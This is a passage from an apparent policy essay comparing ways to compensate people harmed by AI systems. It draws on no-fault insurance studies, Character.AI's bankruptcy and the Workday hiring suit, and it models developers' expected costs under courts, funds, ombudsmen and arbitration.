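Several American states adopted no-fault car insurance in the 1970s. Each driver's insurer pays for that driver's injuries, and nobody can sue over minor ones. If liability makes people drive carefully, deaths should have risen in those states.

Landes (1982), in *Insurance, Liability, and Accidents*, found that no-fault car insurance laws had increased fatal accidents by between 2% and 15%, depending on how far a state restricted lawsuits. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) used data from 1970 to 1998 in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* and estimated an increase of about 6%. But Zador and Lund (1986) reanalysed the early laws and found no increase, and Loughran's RAND study, *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior* (2001), found no significant effect on fatal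 accidents.

The disagreement is not surprising. States chose whether to adopt these laws, and those that did may have differed in other ways. The laws also left people free to sue over deaths and serious injuries, so any effect on deaths had to come indirectly, through drivers becoming generally less careful. Drivers also risk being hurt in their own crashes. Developers don't face that physical risk, so money probably matters more to their decisions.

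Quebec offers a clearer test because it abolished injury suits in 1978 and charged drivers nearly flat premiums. Devlin (1990) estimated in *Some Welfare Implications of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* that fatal accidents rose by almost 10%. Quebec had also made insurance compulsory, which brought more high-risk drivers onto the road, so the end of lawsuits does not explain the whole increase. In December 1992, the province began charging drivers more if they had accumulated penalty points. Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues (2011) found in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* that traffic violations fell by about 15%. Injured people still could not sue, so the change came from the premiums. This is the best evidence that a fund without lawsuits can still affect conduct, though the study measured violations and not injuries.

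### Proposals for AI

*The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes a guarantee scheme to compensate people for unforeseeable harms when ordinary liability cannot. Courts struggle to assign blame for these harms, and insurers struggle to price them. The scheme would help victims, but a fund for harms that are nobody's fault will not do much for prevention unless contributions to it reflect risk.

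Abraham and Rabin (2019) address that problem for self-driving cars in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. They propose that once enough cars drive themselves, manufacturers should pay for every injury arising from the operation of their own vehicles, whether or not there was a defect, and lawsuits should be barred in return. They want to avoid thousands of expensive arguments about whether particular software was defective. Each manufacturer's bill would rise with its own accidents, as in the last row of the earlier table.

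Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 goes part of the way toward a compensation fund. The insurer pays a person injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the manufacturer was responsible. The injured person gets paid without having to understand the software, and the dispute over fault is left to two companies that can afford experts.

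The European Parliament took a similar approach in 2020, in a proposal that did not become law. It asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with a cap of €2 million for death or injury. It rejected a publicly financed compensation fund as a way of filling gaps in insurance.

Other proposals address catastrophes. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, takes the nuclear industry as a model. Each American nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. Trout proposes limited but strict liability and compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers, and expects insurers to inspect developers and press for safer practices. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial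 Intelligence*, also supports compulsory insurance. Weil would add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters, because an uninsurable disaster would leave nobody to collect damages.

The most serious objection is that insurance can weaken incentives as well as strengthen them. Shavell (2005) showed in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* that compulsory cover makes a company more careful if the insurer can observe its care and price accordingly. If the insurer cannot, the company pays the same premium however careful it is. Insurers have few past AI claims to work from, and some don't want to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

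A fund also needs a list of harms. The vaccine table works because a few injuries follow a few products within hours or weeks. An AI fund could define some harms almost as clearly, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car or a customer charged for a subscription after cancelling it. But whether months of conversation with a chatbot contributed to a suicide could not be decided from a table, so a special master would have to hear much the same evidence as a jury.

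### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Experience rating, like the expected-cost formula, assumes that the company can pay. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 protects a company from its creditors while it reorganises or sells its assets. The filing automatically pauses private lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims become creditors who are paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy.

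The families' suits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In its court application, the company also blamed "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Those liabilities reduced what the company could sell for. According to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026), the company's banker told the court that they had deterred bidders, and only one of the 28 potential buyers made an offer, which was unusable.

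A buyer can avoid the problem if the judge agrees. The court-approved notice in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, signed a contract on 16 November that requires the court to find that it has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. When General Motors sold its business to a new company in bankruptcy, the order freed the buyer from claims against the old one, "as is typical", according to JD Supra's *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit*. The argument for such terms is that buyers pay more for a business without old claims attached, and that injured people can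 claim against the proceeds.

The proceeds from Character.ai's bankruptcy sales look small. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports. The two sales would therefore bring in $44.7 million in cash, part of which Disney had apparently advanced before the filing. The company owed more than $50 million when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. If those losses continued until the planned closing on 31 December, they would use up more than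 $20 million, leaving unsecured creditors less than half of what they are owed, even before anyone values the injury claims. The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Families who settled earlier in 2026 are better off if they have already been paid. If Character Technologies still owed them instalments in October, they are creditors for the rest. Claimants may still be able to recover from Google, a defendant in the same suits, because it is not bankrupt. Most injured users of a small AI company's product will have no solvent co-defendant to sue.

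People who have not yet filed a claim are in the weakest position. Character.ai says that its 163 million users are not creditors and that it would tell them about the case through blog posts and links in the app, not by mail (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). But bankruptcy law counts anyone with a claim as a creditor, even if the claim is disputed and has not been filed. A parent who has not yet connected a child's self-harm with the app is unlikely to read the blog, and a court can disallow a claim that arrives after the deadline.

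General Motors' bankruptcy suggests that poor notice can leave the buyer open to lawsuits. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York let some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company despite the sale order, because the old company knew or should have known about the defect and had not directly notified them of the sale. Delaware's courts do not have to follow that ruling, but a family whose child's conversations were on Character Technologies' own servers could make a similar argument.

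The new owner may not have much money either. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, one day before the company named it as a bidder, and an investment firm, Octave Advisors, is behind it, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). People the chatbots harm after the sale could end up suing another company with few assets.

A fund or compulsory insurance would have collected money while Character.AI was still operating, but not much. A 5% levy on the company's best month of revenue comes to $265,000, or about $3.2 million a year, which might not cover a handful of claims over children's deaths. Other developers would have to make up the difference, so careful companies would be paying for a failed one. Compulsory insurance with a realistic premium avoids this, but an insurer that priced the risk to teenagers properly might have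 charged more than Character.AI could afford, forcing it to exclude teenagers from the start or close sooner.

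## How would the four designs handle the same AI harm?

Researchers have studied redress mostly in banks, brokerages, workplaces and hospitals. Their findings are a good guide to AI claims only where the disputes are similar. Four differences between those disputes and AI claims could change how many people claim, how many win and which company pays.

### Do people know that an AI system decided their case?

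Bank customers can see a fee on a statement, and dismissed workers know that they have lost their jobs, but rejected applicants often don't learn that an algorithm was involved. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT. Only 24% had heard of AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Presumably even fewer could tell when such a system had decided their own case. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), most of the 100 students knew that algorithms can be biased, but 37 weren't sure whether they had experienced bias from an AI system, and 41 said they had. The sample is too small to show how common bias is.

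New York City tried to solve this problem by law. Since July 2023, employers that use automated hiring tools must publish a bias audit of the tool and warn applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The law was the first in the world to require such audits of commercial products, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The city received two complaints about the tools in two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller cited in *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The comptroller's staff also made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% were sent to the wrong place, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

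The low number of complaints, two, is more likely to mean that applicants didn't know about the tools or couldn't get through than that hardly anyone had a grievance. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), says applicants are often unaware of AI screening because employers don't disclose it. A right to notice does little to raise claim rates if nobody enforces it.

People who do know may still not blame the company. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies about gender discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable. If jurors and arbitrators react the same way, people harmed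 by AI will win a smaller share of their claims as well as filing fewer.

People harmed by hidden scoring systems would therefore probably file claims at lower rates than researchers measured among bank customers and workers. The measured rates may be about right for chatbots and subscriptions, where people know what they are using.

### What if another company stands between the developer and the victim?

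Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, analyse AI supply chains, in which several companies contribute data, models and software to one product. They distinguish four kinds of redress: stopping a harm, correcting it, paying for it and preventing it. In their main example, a hospital buys a model to transcribe doctors' dictation, and a model from another company to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The dictation company releases an update that works better overall but mistranscribes a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis model uses the faulty records and underestimates some patients' risk, so doctors respond too late.

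Several hospitals stop using the sepsis model. This punishes the wrong company, and the replacement may rely on the same dictation model. The dictation company may never find out. Hopkins and colleagues argue that redress requires a remedy that is technically and legally possible, and that companies must either agree to it or have no choice. A single company that owns the whole chain can find and fix the fault more easily, but it can also hide the cause and blame the hospital. With many independent suppliers, hospitals can switch, but tracing the fault may be impossible.

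The hospital is hypothetical, and Hopkins and colleagues collected no field data. But *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in 43 real disputes. Companies that sold AI tools blamed their customers, and companies that used the tools blamed their staff. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, stressed that its algorithm only advised the people who decided whether to pay for care.

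Research on banks and employers is of little help with this problem, because the bank itself had charged the fee and the employer had dismissed the worker. For AI, the expected-cost formula also needs a term for the share of the cost that the developer ends up paying when someone brings a claim against the deployer.

### Who holds the evidence?

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among the 120 that had ended, claimants who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart thinks selection effects almost certainly explain much of the gap, since people with evidence are more likely to have good lawyers and strong cases. The collection also misses confidential arbitrations. Cases without evidence were more often still unresolved (17 of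 28, compared with 31 of the 140 others).

Derek Mobley's case against Workday shows how much can depend on records the developer holds. To join the age claim, applicants must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Each employer chooses whether to switch the features on, and applicants can't see which employers did. Judge Rita Lin had to order Workday to produce a list of these employers, HR Dive reported.

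More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also pointed out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software is fair, because people who got the job have no reason to join the suit. Workday's stronger argument is that the records the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert could not test for age discrimination. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027, about four years after Mobley sued.

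Arbitration's limits on exchanging documents should hurt claimants like these most. An applicant rejected by software saw nothing of how the decision was made, while an employee who sues over a dismissal saw much of what happened. The gap researchers found between employees' results in arbitration and in court may therefore be wider for claims about scoring systems. These limits should matter less to chatbot users, who can usually save the conversation.

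Stewart proposes letting people test a decision by changing one input, such as their age, and seeing whether the result changes. The company would not have to reveal how its model works. An ombudsman could run these tests for people who would not know what to ask.

### What if one update harms a million people?

One model update can reach all of a developer's customers at once, and Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Hopkins and colleagues cite an ordinary software failure as a precedent. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stranded millions of air travellers.

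Disputes over bank fees are the best comparison, because a rule for charging overdraft fees, like a shared fault in an AI system, affects every customer in the same way. Research on dismissals is less useful because the facts of each dismissal differ. A shared fault should make claims easier to prove, because one good investigation can serve everyone, and the developer's logs may identify everyone affected. But all the claims arrive at once, and a small developer that could have paid them over ten years may be unable to pay them in one year.

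### One million people lose $50 each

Suppose a fault in an AI assistant overcharges one million subscribers $50 each, or $50 million in total. The developer sells the assistant directly, so no deployer is involved. Suppose also that the developer refunds people who complain to an ombudsman or threaten arbitration, since a case fee would cost more than $50. In the calculations below, M marks a figure that researchers measured in another setting and A marks an assumption. The calculations leave out damage to the developer's reputation, which nobody has measured for AI harms.

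| Design | Calculation per person harmed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Court, with a class action | 50% chance of a suit (A) × [13% chance of relief for the class (M) × $25 each (A) × 1.31 to cover the plaintiffs' lawyers (M) + $2 for the defence (A)] | $3.13 |
| Fund, with levies based on each developer's record | 50% notice (A) × 4% apply (M) × $50 | $1.00 |
| Ombudsman | 50% notice (A) × 1% complain (A) × $50 | $0.25 |
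| Arbitration, with a class waiver | 50% notice (A) × 0.02% claim (A) × $50 | $0.005 |

The measured figures come from the CFPB's study of consumer finance. The 0.02% figure favors arbitration because it is far above the yearly rate among credit-card holders. The class action comes out ahead because it needs only one subscriber who notices the harm and one willing lawyer, while the other designs depend on each person to act. It stays ahead of the fund if the chance of a suit is above about 16%.

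Four other changes would alter the ranking:

- **Mass arbitration.** Suppose there is a 50% chance that a law firm files 10,000 claims with the American Arbitration Association and settles them for $500 each. Arbitration would then cost the developer $3.19 per person harmed, slightly more than the class action. But if its terms put similar claims into batches, as OpenAI's do, the figure would fall to between $0.25 and $1. Either way, 99% of the people harmed would get nothing.
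- **A duty to find other victims.** If an ombudsman's regulator made the developer refund everyone affected one time in ten, the ombudsman's figure would rise from $0.25 to about $5.20. It would overtake the class action once the chance of enforcement passed about 6%.
- **A flat levy.** If 40 developers shared the fund's costs equally, the developer at fault would pay 2.5 cents per person harmed.
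- **A deployer in between.** If subscribers had to sue another company, and the developer reimbursed a tenth of its costs, the class action would cost the developer only 31 cents. A fund that billed the developer directly would still cost it $1.

The designs would also produce different information:

| Design | What the developer learns | Who else learns it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | That lawyers think the charge unlawful, and why | Anyone who reads the complaint | The day the suit becomes public, though the outcome may take years |
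| Fund | When and how the fault affected about 20,000 people, if the form asks | The fund's staff, and the public if the fund publishes its data | Probably within months |
| Ombudsman | What about 5,000 people complained of, and any common cause that investigators find | The regulator, and the public once figures appear | Within weeks from customers; several months for published figures |
| Arbitration | That about 100 people object | Almost nobody | Within the 60 days that terms like OpenAI's allow for settlement |

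A billing fault is also fairly easy to fix. Pi and colleagues found four disputes that ended in the year they began, including one over the algorithm that set British school-leavers' grades in 2020. In all four, the harm was immediate, one institution had clearly caused it, and a cheap alternative was available. By contrast, a dispute over the formula Idaho used to set disabled people's care budgets has lasted 14 years. The state first called the formula a trade secret and still hasn't fully carried out the replacement a court required in 2017.

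### A hundred people lose $1 million each

Now suppose the assistant gives dangerous medical advice that injures 100 users. Each user loses $1 million, for a total of $100 million. If half of the users connect the injury with the advice, and half of those look for help, there are 25 possible claimants.

| Design | Calculation per person harmed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fund, with levies based on each developer's record | 25% apply (A) × 48% succeed (M) × $500,000 (A) | $60,000 |
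| Ombudsman | 25% complain (A) × [30% succeed (M) × $500,000 limit (A) + $850 case fee (M)] | $37,700 |
| Court | 25% ask a lawyer (A) × 19% find one (M) × [62% win (M) × 82% of the loss (M) + $250,000 for the defence (A)] | $36,000 |
| Arbitration | 25% ask a lawyer (A) × 11% find one (M) × [46% win (M) × 55% of the loss (M) + $125,000 for the defence (A)] | $10,400 |

The court and arbitration figures come from Colvin and Gough's survey of employees' lawyers. The fund's success rate comes from the US vaccine programme, and the ombudsman's success rate and fee come from Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service.

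The 19% of people who find a lawyer is the weakest measured input because it describes American workers, whose claims are usually far smaller than $1 million. A lawyer who takes a third of the damages has much more reason to accept a $1 million case, provided the evidence is good. If lawyers accepted more than about 32% of the people who asked, court would cost the developer more than the fund. If they accepted everyone, court would cost the developer $189,600 per person harmed and arbitration $94,500. Court would also cost more than the fund if bad publicity cost the developer more than $2.4 million in total, and a developer with many customers could easily lose that much after a trial about injured users.

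The ombudsman's ranking depends on its award limit. A limit of $100,000 instead of $500,000 would cut its figure to about $7,700, below arbitration's. The 30% success rate may also be too high, since people who normally settle disputes over bank charges would have to decide whether bad advice caused an injury. The fund is even more sensitive to its rules, because equal shares among 40 developers would cut its figure to $1,500.

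Arbitration comes last in the table, and a liability cap would weaken it further. If an arbitrator enforced a $100 cap, the developer would pay almost nothing beyond its own legal fees, about $3,400 per person harmed. In practice it would pay less, because few claimants' lawyers would take such a case.

| Design | What the developer learns | Who else learns it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | The medical histories of about 25 applicants, which may reveal a pattern | Doctors, rivals and the public, if the fund publishes its decisions | Years, if the fund is as slow as the vaccine programme |
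| Ombudsman | About 25 complaints and the investigators' findings | Regulators, and anyone who reads the published decisions | Six months for most financial cases, probably longer for injuries |
| Court | How about five people came to harm, and what its own staff knew | Rivals, reporters and regulators, unless the case settles early | Allegations at once, internal documents a year or more later |
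| Arbitration | How about three people came to harm | Usually nobody | About 15 months to a hearing |

A court case gives the most detailed account of the cause, but court covers the fewest people after arbitration. The fund covers more people, but its administrators have no reason to ask what the engineers knew. A developer could need either kind of information. A pattern across 25 medical histories may show which questions the assistant answers badly, and internal emails may show why nobody corrected it.

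### An ombudsman, group claims and a fund together

Suppose a country gives AI users a free ombudsman that publishes complaints by product. It also bans class-action waivers and sets up a fund for claims when there is no solvent company to pay them.

For the $50 losses, published complaints should help lawyers find cases. If publication raises the chance of a class action from 50% to 80% (A), the class action costs the developer $5.01 per person harmed. Refunds through the ombudsman add $0.25, for a total of $5.26, which is more than any single design in the first table would cost the developer. Adding the duty to refund everyone, enforced one time in ten, raises the total to about $9.70.

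If people with $1 million losses sue when they find a lawyer and otherwise go to the ombudsman, the developer's cost is about $67,000 per person harmed, with $36,000 from lawsuits and $30,500 from the ombudsman's cases. This is slightly more than the $60,000 for the fund alone, but the combination doesn't depend on a general levy that charges each developer accurately.

The combination also provides better information. The developer would hear about complaints within weeks, and its rivals and the public would see the figures within months. Lawyers could use those figures to decide which internal documents to ask for. But if people must complain to the company first, as they do in British finance, a developer could refund the most persistent customers before the ombudsman counted their complaints. To fill that gap in the data, the developer would have to report the complaints it settles itself,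 and somebody would have to check the reports.

Even this design makes the developer pay only about 11% of the $50 losses and 7% of the $1 million losses. The share is low for the large losses mainly because half the victims never connect the injury with the advice. If the developer had to search its logs and notify everyone who had received the dangerous answer, and all the victims then made the connection, its expected cost would double to about $133,000 per person harmed. Notification would matter much less for the $50 losses, because a class action can already cover people who noticed nothing.

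The fund is the hardest part to design. It pays only after a developer has failed, so developers still in business have no record of claims on it, and ordinary experience rating can't work. The levy would have to depend on warning signs instead, such as safety complaints to the ombudsman and a developer's lack of money. Quebec charges drivers for penalty points, which is some evidence that this can work.

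Suppose a small developer has $2 million available for claimants. Under the combined design, expected awards for the medical injuries would be about $5.5 million, leaving $3.5 million unpaid. If the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year, a fair levy is $35,000 a year. If safety complaints suggest that the chance is 3%, the levy rises to $105,000, and the developer can save $70,000 a year by fixing the problem. These inputs are all assumptions, and nobody knows how well complaints predict disasters. Billing complaints probably don't predict them at all, so the ombudsman would have to record safety complaints separately.

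The combined design is weakest when a deployer stands between the developer and the victims. If the developer reimbursed only a tenth of the deployer's costs, it would pay about 53 cents per person for the $50 losses and $6,700 for the $1 million losses. It would pay more in both cases under a fund that billed developers directly for every harm. To keep the combined design's advantage, claimants or the ombudsman would need a way to pursue the developer directly. Lin's ruling that Workday could be its customers' agent gives American job applicants one way to do so, and the EU's new product liability rules offer another for physical and psychological injuries.
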